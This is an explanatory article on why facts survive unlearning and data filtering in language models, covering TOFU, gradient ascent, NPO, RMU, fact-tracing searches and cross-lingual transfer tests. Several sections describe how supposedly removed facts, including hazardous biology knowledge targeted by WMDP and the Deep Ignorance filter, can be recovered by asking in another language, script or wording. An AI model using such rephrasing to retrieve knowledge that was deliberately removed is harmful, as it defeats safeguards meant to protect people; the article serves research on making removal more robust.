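# How facts survive removal from language models through other languages, code and structured data

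## What does it mean to remove a fact from a language model?

A large language model is a neural network that learns from a very large collection of writing to predict the next token of a text (a word or a piece of one). It also learns facts in the process, so a model trained on enough text about a novelist can usually name her birthplace without looking it up. A developer may want to remove a fact because the person it describes has invoked the "right to be forgotten" in European data protection law, because a publisher objects to the use of its books, or because the fact could help somebody build a weapon. The developer can remove the text containing the fact from the training data or alter the model after training. Both methods usually start from English prose, but the same fact may also appear in a Spanish newspaper, a spreadsheet, a database or a program.

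Take an invented novelist, Mirela Tandove, born in Aveiro. Suppose the training data contain her birthplace five times:

| Form | Entry in the training data |
|---|---|
| English sentence | Mirela Tandove was born in Aveiro. |
| Spanish sentence | Mirela Tandove nació en Aveiro. |
| Table row | Tandove, Mirela; 1961; Aveiro; novelist |
| Wikidata-style triple | (Mirela Tandove, place of birth, Aveiro) |
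| Python dictionary | {"name": "Mirela Tandove", "birthplace": "Aveiro"} |

The developer removes the English sentence and leaves the rest.

### Facts as triples and as weights

A *fact triple* reduces a fact to a subject, a relation and an object. *The Structure of Relation Decoding Linear Operators in Large Language Models* (2025) represents "Paris is the capital city of France" as (Paris, capital city of, France). Wikidata, the public database that supplies facts to Wikipedia, stores its statements in roughly this shape. The *form* of a fact is its language, script, wording or data format. Triples let researchers say that two texts carry the same fact even if its form differs. For example, all five entries about Tandove contain the same triple in different forms.

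A trained model's facts lie in how billions of numbers, its *weights*, work together, not in a list of triples. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) places the factual connections mainly in the MLP (or feed-forward) layers, which take an internal signal for one thing and add signals for the things associated with it. *Towards Understanding Continual Factual Knowledge Acquisition of Language Models* (2026) studies a simplified version of this, a module that maps the tokens of a subject and a relation to the token of an object. In this picture, "Tandove" and "born in" together raise the probability of "Aveiro". Whether the Spanish "nació en" does so through the same weights depends on how far the model has formed a shared representation, an internal state that encodes the fact in the same way whatever the input language.

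### Filtering and unlearning

*Data filtering* removes documents or sentences before the model trains on them. *Unlearning* changes the weights of a trained model so that it behaves as if it had never seen the chosen data. Bogen, Cooper and colleagues (2024) point out in *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* that a training example can be deleted from a dataset, but nobody can find and delete it inside a model's weights. The clean solution is therefore to delete the text and train a new model from scratch. Unlearning is a cheaper substitute, used because retraining a large model is very expensive and removal requests may keep coming from thousands of people.

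The standard setup splits the training data into a *forget set*, which holds the examples whose content must be removed, and a *retain set*, which holds everything else. *Negative Preference Optimization* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2024) states the goal as making the model behave like one trained on the retain set alone. Researchers use this *retain-only reference model* as the standard for complete removal. *Residual access* is the share of a fact's original recall, measured above the reference model's recall, that remains after unlearning. It is zero when the unlearned model recalls the fact only as well as the reference model does.

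The reference model is a good standard for removing a *fact* only if the forget set covers every form in which the fact occurs, which nobody can easily check for a model trained on the web. In the Tandove example, if the forget set contains only the English sentence, the retain set still contains the Spanish sentence, the table row, the triple and the dictionary. A reference model trained on those four may well answer "Aveiro". An unlearned model that gives the same answer would match its reference perfectly and count as a success, although the fact is still there. Bogen and colleagues call a removal like this under-inclusive. In their example, a developer can remove every copyrighted image of Spiderman that turns up in the data and still leave photographs of people in Spiderman costumes.

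### TOFU, the standard test set

Researchers avoid this problem by inventing facts. For *TOFU* (Task of Fictitious Unlearning), Maini, Feng and colleagues (2024) had OpenAI's GPT-4 write 20 question-answer pairs about each of 200 fictitious authors. They fixed attributes such as birthplace, birth year, genre and the parents' occupations in advance, partly because GPT-4 otherwise kept producing authors born around 1975 with books about tides and shadows. Since no earlier text mentions these people, the dataset is the "exact and only source" of the facts in it.

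An experiment with TOFU has three steps. Researchers first fine-tune an existing model on all 4,000 pairs, which means they continue its training on this small dataset. For Meta's Llama-2-7B, this raised the overlap between its answers and the correct ones from 0.36 to 0.98 out of 1. Next they unlearn some of the authors. *Can LLMs Truly Forget?* (2026) lists three standard sizes: 2 authors (40 pairs, or 1% of the data), 10 authors (200 pairs, 5%) and 20 authors (400 pairs, 10%). Finally they compare the result with a reference model fine-tuned only on the remaining authors.

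TOFU gives the unlearned model two scores. *Forget quality* is the p-value of a statistical test that compares the unlearned model with the reference model on how probable each makes correct answers relative to wrong ones in the forget set. A value near 1 means the test detects no difference between the models, and a value below 0.05 means it detects one. *Model utility*, which also has a maximum of 1, combines performance on the retained authors, real authors and general knowledge.

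The comparison with a reference model matters even for invented people. Maini and colleagues asked GPT-4 to choose each author's name to suit the birthplace, so a model that was never trained on text about an author might still guess the country from the name. A correct answer after unlearning is evidence that the fact survived only to the extent that the reference model does worse.

TOFU is a clean test because it is artificial. Its facts enter the model late, through fine-tuning, as English questions and answers, whereas models learn most real facts during their original training, in many wordings. In *OpenUnlearning*, a shared framework for testing unlearning methods, Dorna, Mekala and colleagues (2025) criticised TOFU for testing with the same questions it trains on, and they added paraphrased questions. Xiang, Ohrimenko and colleagues (2026), in *Multilingual Unlearning in LLMs*, translated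 the question-answer pairs into Chinese, German, Russian and Turkish. This let them teach a model a fact in one language, unlearn it in another and ask for it in a third.

### How the main unlearning methods work

Most methods continue training with a changed objective. Write *x* for a question in the forget set, *y* for its correct answer, and π<sub>θ</sub>(*y*|*x*) for the probability that a model with weights θ gives to that answer. Normal training raises this probability. *Gradient ascent* runs the process backwards by minimising

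$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{GA}}(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\in \text{forget set}}\big[\log \pi_\theta(y\mid x)\big].$$

If *x* is "Where was Mirela Tandove born?" and *y* is "Aveiro", each step makes "Aveiro" less likely. But the logarithm has no lower limit, and Zhang and colleagues show with a simple classifier that the steps do not shrink once the model has lost the answer, so the weights keep drifting. In their TOFU experiments, the model's utility soon fell to zero and its output turned to gibberish, a failure they call catastrophic collapse.

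*Gradient difference* adds ordinary training on the retain set, so one part of the objective makes the forget-set answers less likely while another keeps the retain-set answers likely.

*Negative preference optimization* (NPO), which Zhang and colleagues proposed, puts a brake on gradient ascent. It multiplies each example's gradient by the weight

$$\frac{2\,\pi_\theta(y\mid x)^\beta}{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)^\beta+\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)^\beta},$$

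where π<sub>ref</sub> is the model before unlearning (not the retain-only reference model) and β is a constant that the developer chooses. The weight equals 1 at the start and falls towards 0 as the answer becomes much less likely than it used to be.

Fan, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Simplicity Prevails*, argue that the old model is a poor basis for comparison here. In their tests, NPO did too little to remove short answers and answers the model had strongly memorised. Their variant, *SimNPO*, adjusts for answer length instead of comparing with the old model.

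*Preference training towards "I don't know"* trains the model to give a refusal in place of the fact. Maini and colleagues trained the model on questions about the facts to be removed, with one of 100 such refusals as the answer. Xiang and colleagues paired each refusal with the true answer and trained the model to prefer the refusal. Both methods reward a new response to a question, which the model can learn without losing the fact.

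Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) introduced *representation misdirection for unlearning* (RMU) in *The WMDP Benchmark*, along with a test of hazardous knowledge in biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. *Don't Forget It! Conditional Sparse Autoencoder Clamping Works for Unlearning* (2025) describes RMU as using forget data, retain data and a loss computed directly on the model's internal representations. According to *Feature-Selective Representation Misdirection for Machine Unlearning* (2025), the training disturbs those representations in a few MLP layers, which prevents later layers from using them.

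Fan and colleagues compared most of these methods on TOFU, unlearning 10 of the 200 authors from a chat version of Llama-2-7B:

| Method | Forget quality | Model utility |
|---|---|---|
| No unlearning | 0.00 | 0.62 |
| Gradient ascent | below 0.01 | 0.00 |
| Gradient difference | below 0.01 | 0.56 |
| "I don't know" training | below 0.01 | 0.57 |
| NPO | 0.79 | 0.57 |
| SimNPO | 0.99 | 0.58 |
| Retain-only reference model | 1.00 | 0.62 |

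Dorna and colleagues also ranked SimNPO first in their own comparison of eight methods, though they had reservations about the ranking procedure. The table covers only English questions about facts that the model learned in English, and for those the problem looks almost solved.

### Two causes of survival

After the developer has removed the English sentence, a user asks in Spanish where Tandove was born, and the model answers "Aveiro". This can happen for two different reasons.

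One cause of survival is a *leftover copy*. The model learned the birthplace from the Spanish sentence, the table row, the triple or the dictionary. This is the cause that matters for filtering, because if a filter removes only the English sentence, the model still trains on the other four. Leftover copies also make unlearning harder, and some methods may reinforce them. Everything outside the forget set belongs to the retain set by definition, so gradient difference may sample the Spanish sentence as a retain example and train the model to keep it.

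The other is a *narrow change*. Here the English sentence may have been the only source, and the model could answer in Spanish because it carried the fact over from English. Unlearning then changed the response to English questions but had little effect on other ways of asking. Only unlearning can fail this way, because a filtered model that was never trained on the fact in any form has no stored fact to recover, though it can still guess the answer or infer it from related data. Maini and colleagues already worried that an algorithm might change a model's outputs only for queries close to a particular one.

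*Linguistic Loopholes in LLM Unlearning* (Skow, Chaudhari and colleagues, 2026) includes a small example of how narrow the change can be. The researchers unlearned the genre in which one invented author writes, using Hindi questions spelled in Latin letters and answers in the usual Hindi script. For the question in Latin letters, the probability of the correct answer (adjusted for its length) fell from 0.538 to less than 0.001. For the same question in Hindi script, it fell only from 0.984 to 0.955. Wording also matters, though less in their example. After unlearning, the right name still had a probability of 0.827 when an English request began "Tell me the full name of the author", compared with 0.621 for a "What is" question with the same content.

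The researchers picked these single items as illustrations, so they show that the effect exists but are weak evidence of how common it is. Other work provides similar evidence. Dorna and colleagues cite an experiment in which just paraphrasing the questions raised the scores of supposedly unlearned models tenfold. *Behavioral Forgetting Is Not Privacy in Machine Unlearning* (2026) reports that forgetting often carries over between closely related languages but can weaken considerably across more distant languages and scripts, to a degree that depends on the direction of transfer.

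Unlearning may change only a narrow set of a model's answers without removing the fact behind them. Bogen and colleagues class most unlearning methods for generative models as *suppression*, meaning that they make an output less likely without guaranteeing that the information has left the weights. *SoK* (2025), a survey, also distinguishes methods that aim at removal from those that aim only at suppression, and describes full removal as hard to guarantee. If the weights still link Tandove to Aveiro, asking in another form may be enough to retrieve the fact. *Unlearning in LLMs* (Lizzo and Heck, 2026) lists unlearning across languages as an open problem.

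If leftover copies are the cause, the developer has to find them in every language and format, either before training or before drawing up the forget set. If the cause is a narrow change, listing more documents may not help, because there may be no others to list, and the unlearning itself has to remove the fact in other languages and formats too. Experiments on TOFU can isolate the narrow change, because if a model learned about an author only from English text and then unlearned that text, a surviving Spanish answer cannot come from a Spanish copy. With a model trained on the open web, such an answer doesn't show by itself whether the cause is leftover copies, a narrow change or both.

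## Why do searches for a fact's source documents miss some copies?

A developer has to find a leftover copy of a fact before removing it. *Fact tracing* means finding the training documents from which a model learned a fact. A developer can search for documents that contain the names in the fact, rank documents by how well their words or meaning match the fact, or use the model's gradients to estimate which documents made the model more likely to state the fact. These methods can all miss copies in other languages and formats, though for different reasons.

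### Matching names

The simplest search looks for documents that contain both the subject and the object of a fact triple. It ignores the relation, on the assumption that a document containing both "Tandove" and "Aveiro" probably connects them.

A search for "Mirela Tandove" and "Aveiro" finds the Spanish sentence "Mirela Tandove nació en Aveiro" because it keeps the English spellings of both names. The search also finds the Python dictionary and the triple. It misses the table row, where the name is "Tandove, Mirela", and it would miss a Russian article with both names in Cyrillic.

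Researchers therefore search with lists of aliases. In *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining*, Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues (2024) counted a passage as relevant to a fact if it contained at least one alias of each entity in the fact. They dropped aliases of fewer than three characters, which is sensible for English but would exclude 巴黎, the Chinese name for Paris.

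Such lists have to be long, because any spelling of the subject can occur with any spelling of the object. Take a few possibilities for Tandove:

| | Spellings | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | Mirela Tandove; Tandove, Mirela; M. Tandove; Мирела Тандове; Μιρέλα Ταντόβε; ミレラ・タンドヴェ | 6 |
| Object | Aveiro; Авейру; Αβέιρο; アヴェイロ; the city's Wikidata number | 5 |

That makes 6 × 5 = 30 string pairs for one fact, although some of them (a Greek name beside a Japanese city) will hardly ever occur. A search for "Mirela Tandove" with "Aveiro" covers one of the 30 pairs, and a developer who has three of the six names and three of the five cities covers only 9. Russian also changes the ending of the first name with its role in the sentence (Мирелы, Миреле, Мирелу, Мирелой), which brings the subject to 10 spellings and the total to 50 pairs. A search program can easily look for any of ten names together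 with any of five cities, but it is hard to know which names and spellings to list.

Even a search with a complete list of names can miss copies in structured data. A program may store "Mirela" and "Tandove" in separate fields, or give the birthplace as number 17 and define that number in another file. A raw Wikidata export may contain the whole triple as codes. A model can learn the birthplace from such data only if it also links the codes to the names, but if it does, name matching will not find the source.

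Missed copies also distort research on transfer between languages. Zhao and colleagues' study of the multilingual model mBERT and an experiment that deletes facts from Persian training text both depend on knowing which languages a fact appeared in during training. If a search overlooks one spelling, researchers can mistake what the model learned from a leftover copy for transfer from another language.

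### Keyword and embedding search

BM25, a standard ranking formula for search engines, scores a document by the query words it contains and gives more weight to rarer words. It ignores word order, so the table row scores well on the query "Mirela Tandove was born in Aveiro". The Spanish sentence matches on the names but not on "born". The Russian article shares no words with the query and scores zero. For code, the score depends on how the search program splits text into words. A name in quotation marks is easy to match, but the program may treat a variable called `mirela_tandove` as a single word that doesn't match the query.

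Embedding search uses a neural network to turn the query and every document into vectors, then ranks the documents by how close their vectors are to the query's. It can match "born" with "nació", or a Latin spelling with a Cyrillic one, only if the network has learned to place them close together. A table row with no verb and little context may also get a vector far from that of a full question.

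### How TrackStar estimates influence

Influence methods compare passages by how they would change the model instead of by their wording. The gradient for a passage gives the direction to change each weight so that the model predicts that passage better. If a training passage and the answer to a question have similar gradients, training on the passage probably made the answer more likely, even if the two have no words in common.

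TrackStar, the method of Chang and colleagues, turns each text *x* into a vector *g*(*x*). It scores the influence of a training passage *a* on a query *b* (a prompt with its answer) by the cosine of the angle between their vectors:

$$\text{influence}(a,b)=\frac{g(a)\cdot g(b)}{\lVert g(a)\rVert\,\lVert g(b)\rVert},\qquad g(x)=R^{-1/2}\,P\left(\frac{\nabla L(x)}{\sqrt{V}}\right).$$

Here *L*(*x*) is the model's loss, or prediction error, on the text.

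The calculation goes as follows:

1. Compute the gradient of the model's loss. For a training passage this covers every token, and for a query only the tokens of the answer.
2. Divide by √*V*, where *V* estimates the usual squared size of each weight's gradient. This stops a few weights with large gradients from dominating the score.
3. Multiply by a random matrix *P*, which shrinks the gradient from billions of numbers to 65,536. Even then, the index for the whole training set takes up 87 terabytes.
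4. Multiply by *R*<sup>−1/2</sup>, which plays down directions that many gradients have in common. *R* is a weighted mix of one matrix computed from training passages and another from the queries, so wording that recurs in the queries, such as "was born in the city of", counts for less.
5. Scale the result to length 1. Without this step, long irrelevant passages often came out on top.
6. Take the dot product of the passage's vector and the query's vector, and rank all passages by it.

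The way these methods work suggests how each would treat the different forms of the Tandove fact:

| Form | Name matching | BM25 | Embedding search | Influence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Translation with the names unchanged | Finds it | Matches the names only | Finds it if the network covers both languages | Can find it if the model treats both languages alike |
| Transliterated names | Misses them unless they are on the list | Misses them | Depends on the network | Depends on the model |
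| Table row | Needs the reversed name on the list | Matches well | May rank it low | A long table dilutes the row's gradient |
| Code literal | Needs both names written out | Depends on how it splits words | Depends on the network | A long file dilutes the line's gradient |

The dilution arises because TrackStar computes one gradient for a whole passage, so a single row competes with all the others.

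Chang and colleagues trained a model with 8 billion parameters on C4, a collection of 365 million passages of English web text, and asked it questions in English. They tested none of the cross-language cases, so their results don't show whether TrackStar would find a Spanish source for an English question.

### Documents that state a fact and documents that move the answer

Within English, Chang and colleagues compared the methods on 5,415 facts in two ways. First, they used a separate language model to judge whether at least one of the ten top-ranked passages stated the fact. A check by hand found that about one in eight of these judgments was wrong. Second, they trained the finished model for one more step on each of the ten passages separately and measured the average rise in the probability of the correct answer.

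| Method | Facts with a stating passage in the top ten | Average rise in the answer's probability |
|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 84.5% | 0.83% |
| Gecko (embedding search) | 82.6% | 0.54% |
| TrackStar | 51.5% | 2.11% |

BM25 was much better than TrackStar at finding passages that state a fact, but TrackStar's passages moved the prediction over twice as much. BM25's wrong picks don't fully explain this gap. In a smaller test on Wikipedia, training on sentences already marked as stating the fact raised the answer's probability by 0.52%, while training on TrackStar's choices raised it by 0.90%.

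Many of the influential passages only make the answer easier to guess. When the question was where Alemayehu Shumye died, the top passage was about a different Alemayehu, a professor who writes about Ethiopia, and the second was a comment on a song with "Addis Ababa" in its title. The model may have guessed the city from the first name. For a developer who wants to remove a stated fact, passages like these are mostly false alarms, but they help explain why a model can still answer after every statement of the fact has been removed.

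BM25 scored 84.5% on a test that required only one good passage among the first ten. A developer who wants to delete a fact needs to find every copy. If a fact had 500 copies, BM25 could pass the test and still rank hundreds of them far down the list.

TrackStar also does worse on very common facts. When a fact had 10,000 or more mentions in C4, a smaller share of the top results stated it. Chang and colleagues suggest that the model learned some of these facts early, so their gradients had become small by the end of training. Ambiguous questions in the dataset also contributed.

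Some of the published examples are lists and records. A genealogical entry with dates, places and parents ranked first for a question about a Dutchman's native language. A page of postal and area codes ranked first for the location of a "city", and a record label's credits for an Amsterdam orchestra ranked first for the home country of the Munich Symphony Orchestra. But Chang and colleagues sorted the passages by whether they stated the fact and which names they contained, not by format. The examples therefore show that ranking by influence can find record-like text, but not how reliably it does so.

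In *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) traced English facts in smaller models with TrackStar and another influence method, K-FAC. For their Wikipedia model, 66% of K-FAC's top ten sentences contained only one of the fact's two entities, and 19% contained both. Fragments with no finite verb, such as "Buenos Aires, October 23," made up 22%. They attribute this to scaling every gradient to length 1, which gives a single name in a very short text a lot of weight. A short table row might rank highly for the same reason, whether or not it states the fact.

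### Does removing the documents found remove the fact?

The most direct test of a search is to train a model again without the documents it found. Nadkarni, Elazar and colleagues (2025), in *Rewriting History*, did this for short stretches of training with OLMo 2, a family of open models whose developers also publish the training data and intermediate versions. They chose facts that the model began to answer correctly at a given point and searched the data from just before that point for documents containing both names as exact strings. Then they went back to the earlier version of the model and repeated that stretch of training with the matching documents replaced. Despite the title, they did not reword these documents. They swapped in unrelated ones of almost exactly the same length and kept everything else in the same order. (They edited text only in a separate study of gender bias, where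 they exchanged pronouns.)

Accuracy on the chosen facts fell, with little effect on other facts, but it stayed 30.7 to 66.5 percentage points above a baseline that always gives the most common answer for the relation. When Nadkarni and colleagues replaced every document that mentioned either name, the learning disappeared completely. That meant replacing 17% to 44% of the documents, compared with 0.5% to 4.7% when replacing only those with both names.

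They also tried BM25 and embedding search on exam questions, replacing about 1,000 documents per question. On the science test SciQ, the smaller model's accuracy on questions it had just learned fell from 89.8% to 48.3% with BM25 and to 59.4% with embedding search, against a baseline of 25.0%. BM25 lowered accuracy more than embedding search in every comparison of this kind, but never to the baseline.

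Missed documents can't account for all the remaining recall. Nadkarni and colleagues changed only one early stretch of the data, so the model had already been trained on any copies that came before it. They also note that a model might learn a fact by combining several documents, none of which states it. The searches also returned many documents that didn't supply the fact. GPT-5, an OpenAI model, judged that only 9.8% to 61.3% of a sample of the matches contained enough information to answer the question, depending on the dataset and search method.

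Sindlinger and colleagues trained models from scratch to avoid the problem of earlier copies. They deleted sentences containing both of a fact's entities, including known aliases and words such as "French" for France. They also deleted sentences containing only one entity, unless it had 30,000 or more mentions, because deleting every sentence about France, for example, would have removed too much of the corpus. On 3,221 facts with enough support in Wikipedia, accuracy fell by just 3.2 points, from 20.5% to 17.3%.

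The deletion had a larger effect than that small drop suggests. An accuracy of 20.5% means that the full model had learned about 660 facts, and the filtered model failed on 261 of them. It partly offset this loss by getting other facts right, in part because the deletion had removed some plausible wrong answers. Still, around 400 of the 660 facts survived, even though the search for source documents was much broader than most developers would attempt. Sindlinger and colleagues acknowledge that their alias lists may have missed some spellings. Informed guessing is another likely reason, and the experiment cannot separate the two.

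### Can influence methods find sources in another language?

An early study suggests that they can, at least for some tasks. In *How do languages influence each other?*, Choenni, Garrette and Shutova (2023) fine-tuned XLM-R, a multilingual model, on 2,000 examples in each of five languages. They then listed the 100 most influential training examples for each test item using TracIn, a forerunner of TrackStar that adds up gradient similarity over training.

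Test items relied most on examples in their own language, but a large part of the top examples were in other languages. When Choenni and colleagues doubled the training data for one language, over half of the top examples for that language were still in other languages, except for Korean. Many of the examples in other languages were direct translations of influential examples in the test language. The share was about 60% in a task on whether one sentence follows from another, and 31% to 46% in a task on recognising paraphrases. A search that uses gradients can therefore find translations of a text.

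Script seems to have affected the results. In the paraphrase task, Korean examples made up about 13% of the top lists for the other languages, but only about 11% of those Korean examples were written entirely in Korean script. The rest contained some other script, which Choenni and colleagues suggest may have helped the model connect the languages. If so, a search by influence may also miss fully transliterated names, though probably less often than a word search does.

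These were classification tasks with small datasets, two of the three made up of translations of the same examples, which is different from recalling a birthplace from a web-sized corpus. When Choenni and colleagues left Korean out of the training data, the model still reached 74% accuracy on Korean, but it relied on different examples. Only 5% of the new top examples were translations of the Korean ones that had mattered before. For Spanish the figure was 14%. Similarly, if only the most influential copies of a fact are deleted, a model may still learn it from copies that had ranked low in influence.

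### Filters learn from examples too

A developer who wants to remove a whole subject, such as knowledge relevant to biological weapons, cannot list every fact in it, so they usually train a classifier to recognise the documents. The classifier can miss documents that differ from its training examples.

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, describe their filter in unusual detail. The first stage is a list of 6,178 technical terms, which a language model extracted from 15,231 biology papers. A document with at least two of these terms goes on to the second stage, a small neural network that decides whether to remove it. (In the stricter version of the filter, two terms are enough for removal.)

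O'Brien and colleagues warn that their expert-labelled examples are almost all scientific papers, and that a classifier trained on them may do poorly on other kinds of text. They therefore had a language model rewrite each hazardous paper as a lecture transcript, an exam and an article, and they added web pages that another model had labelled. The classifier trained on 67,517 examples of text to remove. About 90% of these were the original papers or rewrites of them, so the examples varied more in style than in content. None of the papers was rewritten as a table, a set of triples or a program.

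The term list caught 98% of the hazardous documents in a test set from the same sources. That figure covers papers, their rewrites and pages from an English web corpus, so it doesn't show how well the list works on Spanish lecture notes or a spreadsheet of virus mutations. The filter's two stages would probably fail on different documents. Many of the terms are species names, gene names or catalogue codes, such as "aedes albopictus" and "kc207813", which look the same in a Spanish paper or a data table, but others, such as "viral assembly", do not. When a foreign-language or tabular document contains two of the terms, the milder version of the filter passes it to a network that was trained on few documents like it, if any.

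The filter worked on the English corpus it was built for. On multiple-choice questions about hazardous biology that were hard to answer by elimination, the strict version lowered the model's accuracy from 43.0% to 35.4%, where guessing would give 25%. When the model had to rate each answer without seeing the others, accuracy fell from 36.3% to 24.4%. A corpus with more languages or more structured data would be harder to filter, because more copies would look unlike anything in the filter's training set.

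## How often can a model recall in one language a fact it read only in another?

Suppose a filter removes every English statement of Tandove's birthplace and leaves the Spanish sentence. Whether the model can still answer "Aveiro" when asked in English then depends on *cross-lingual transfer*, which means recalling in one language a fact learned from text in another. Most studies of transfer use existing models as they are and look for facts that the models probably read in only one language.

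### Questions from single-language Wikipedia articles

Goldman, Shaham and colleagues built the ECLeKTic test (*ECLEKTIC*, 2025) from Wikipedia articles that existed in only one of 12 languages. For instance, only the German edition had an article on Tobias Meister, who usually dubs Brad Pitt into German. Google's Gemini wrote a question and answer from the opening sentences of each article. Human annotators then removed general-knowledge questions and added context that a foreign reader would need. This left 384 questions, each in all 12 languages. The tested models answer from memory, and another model marks their answers.

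The test gives two scores. A question's *source language* is the language of its article, and a *target language* is any other language in which the model is asked the question.

$$\text{overall}=\frac{\text{right in source and target}}{\text{all cases}},\qquad \text{transfer}=\frac{\text{right in source and target}}{\text{right in source}}$$

If a model answers 60 of 100 German questions correctly in German, and 36 of those 60 in Korean as well, its overall score is 36% and its transfer score is 60%.

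Piratla, Jain and colleagues (2025) later ran the test on newer models in *Rethinking Cross-Lingual Gaps via Response Variance*. Their "transfer score" is the same measure as Goldman and colleagues' overall score. Each study reported two of the three percentages in the table below, and the third is calculated from those two by division.

| Model | Right in source language | Overall | Transfer |
|---|---|---|---|
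| GPT-5 | 65% | 51% | 79% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 68% | 51% | 76% |
| GPT-5 mini | 40% | 29% | 72% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 60% | 40% | 67% |
| GPT-4o | 58% | 39% | 67% |
| Gemini 2.0 Pro | 64% | 42% | 65% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 56% | 35% | 62% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 57% | 34% | 61% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 44% | 24% | 53% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 22% | 9% | 40% |
| Mistral Nemo | 18% | 7% | 39% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 12% | 3% | 24% |
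| OLMo 2 7B | 9% | 2% | 17% |

The best of these models transferred more than three-quarters of the facts they could recall in the source language. All of the models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may do better. The lowest scores are based on very few facts, since OLMo 2 answered only about 36 of the 384 questions correctly in the source language. In the Qwen 2.5 series, transfer improved with size up to around 14 billion parameters, then levelled off, with a further fivefold increase adding only about 7 points. The overall score kept rising because the larger models knew more facts to begin with.

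Transfer scores also depend heavily on the questions. On *LiveCLKTBench* (2025), a test with questions about music, films and sports, Qwen 2.5 7B had a transfer score of 75% and OLMo 2 7B had a score of 57%, each more than three times its score on ECLeKTic.

A shared script makes transfer easier. For Gemini 2.0 Pro, the scores ranged from 23.5% (Portuguese to Japanese) to 100% (German to Indonesian). Those extremes come from only 28 Portuguese and 16 German questions, so the exact figures are unreliable, but the broader pattern is clearer. Indonesian is unrelated to the European languages in the test but shares their Latin alphabet, and facts transferred between it and them about as well as among the European languages. Facts from Hindi articles transferred to other languages 78.6% of the time on average, while facts from other languages transferred to Hindi only 59.6% of the time.

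Some facts that a model fails to give are still in its weights. Goldman and colleagues gave Gemini 2.0 Flash progressively stronger hints:

| Prompt | Transfer |
|---|---|
| Question only | 62.3% |
| Advice to use knowledge from another language | 64.4% |
| Name of the source language | 70.0% |
| Name of the source language and title of the article | 75.8% |
| Text of the article | 96.0% |

The title may sometimes give away part of the answer, but the name of a language can do little more than help the model find what it already knows. *Cross-Lingual Exploration for Parametric Knowledge* (2026) also reports that prompting models through other languages brought out ECLeKTic facts that the models had failed to recall when asked ordinary questions. A wrong answer to one plain question is therefore weak evidence that a fact is gone.

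### From other languages into English

A developer who filters only English text needs to know how well a model can recall in English the facts it read in other languages. Kang and Kim (2025), in *LLMs Are Globally Multilingual Yet Locally Monolingual*, selected multiple-choice questions that depend on factual knowledge from Chinese, Korean and Arabic test sets, and asked them in the original language and in English translation.

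| Model | Chinese → English | Korean → English | Arabic → English |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite | 71.7% → 61.2% | 78.1% → 67.6% | 83.8% → 77.5% |
| GPT-4o mini | 57.7% → 52.8% | 69.6% → 62.1% | 79.9% → 74.7% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 63.9% → 59.1% | 65.5% → 62.8% | 71.4% → 75.5% |
| Mistral Small 24B | 60.5% → 54.5% | 63.6% → 60.3% | 61.6% → 66.5% |

In ten of the twelve comparisons, the model scored 3 to 10 points lower in English. In the other two, both involving Arabic, it scored higher in English. Telling Gemini to think in Chinese when it received the English version recovered about 3 of the 10 points it had lost.

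These losses are small, which suggests that if the Korean copies of a fact stayed in the training data, English users would keep much of their access to it. But the results probably overstate transfer, because many of these facts may also have been in the models' English training data, and models can get some multiple-choice questions right by guessing. Machine translation may have made some English questions harder, which would have lowered the measured transfer.

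### A missing article is not a missing fact

ECLeKTic has a similar weakness. Goldman and colleagues assume that a model will have read little or nothing about a topic in a language whose Wikipedia has no article on it. But the fact may appear in that language in an article on something else, on a news site or in a database. One question, taken from a Hindi article, asks which body part of a goddess fell at Pavagadh. Piratla and colleagues report that models answered it correctly in almost every language, and that the name "Pavagadh" appears on the web in Hindi, English and Korean. The correct English answer may therefore have come from English text. In the other nine languages, transfer is a better explanation, though models may have guessed correctly or the name may appear under an overlooked spelling.

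Goldman and colleagues checked their assumption with a second set of 964 questions, drawn from heavily viewed articles that at least one of the 12 Wikipedias lacked. People are more likely to write about such topics outside Wikipedia, so if copies in the target language explained most of the apparent transfer, the scores should have risen sharply. Transfer rose only from 65.0% to 67.8% for Gemini 2.0 Pro, and fell from 60.8% to 56.8% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. These results weakly support the assumption, but the two sets of questions may differ in difficulty.

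Controlled experiments can avoid the problem. *Probing Factual Knowledge Transfer with Training Data Interventions* (2026) describes an experiment that deletes facts from Persian training text, and *Why Pretraining Fails to Share Cross-Lingual Knowledge* (2026) describes one that adds invented facts in chosen languages. If a model's developers have published its training data, searching that data takes fewer resources.

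### Searching the training data: mBERT and OLMo

Zhao, Yoshinaga and Oba (2024), in *Tracing the Roots of Facts in Multilingual Language Models*, did this for mBERT, an early and much smaller model trained on Wikipedia in 103 languages. They had it fill in blanks such as "The Beatles play [blank] music" in 53 languages, and sorted the facts it got right into three types:

- *Independent* facts activate different neurons in different languages, as if the model had learned each one separately.
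- *Shared* facts activate similar neurons, and the training text states them in each language.
- *Transferred* facts also activate similar neurons, but the training text in one of the languages doesn't seem to contain them.

A model can share its representation of a fact between some languages but represent the same fact separately in others. When mBERT completed a sentence about where William Pitt the Younger worked, its neuron activity was similar in English and German, and similar in Indonesian and Malay, but differed between the two pairs.

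Zhao and colleagues counted a fact as absent from a language's Wikipedia if they found no passage containing both its subject and its object. Many of the absent facts that mBERT got right were easy to guess. For example, the names alone suggest that Sega Sports R&D belongs to Sega and that Go Hyeon-jeong speaks Korean. Few facts remained after they excluded such cases. One was that the series *Crime & Punishment* originally aired on NBC.

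Even this remainder may include facts that mBERT had read in the same language. The search left out lists, tables and headers, so it would have missed a fact that appeared only in a table. mBERT may not have been trained on the tables either, because Zhao and colleagues followed the procedure its developers had used to prepare its training text. But for a model trained on whole web pages, the same search would lead researchers to wrongly count facts that appeared only in tables as transferred from another language.

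Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining*, studied a larger and more modern model, OLMo-7B, whose training data are mostly English. They tested 1,197 facts in 12 languages at many points during training. For each fact and language, they counted the training documents that contained both names as written in that language.

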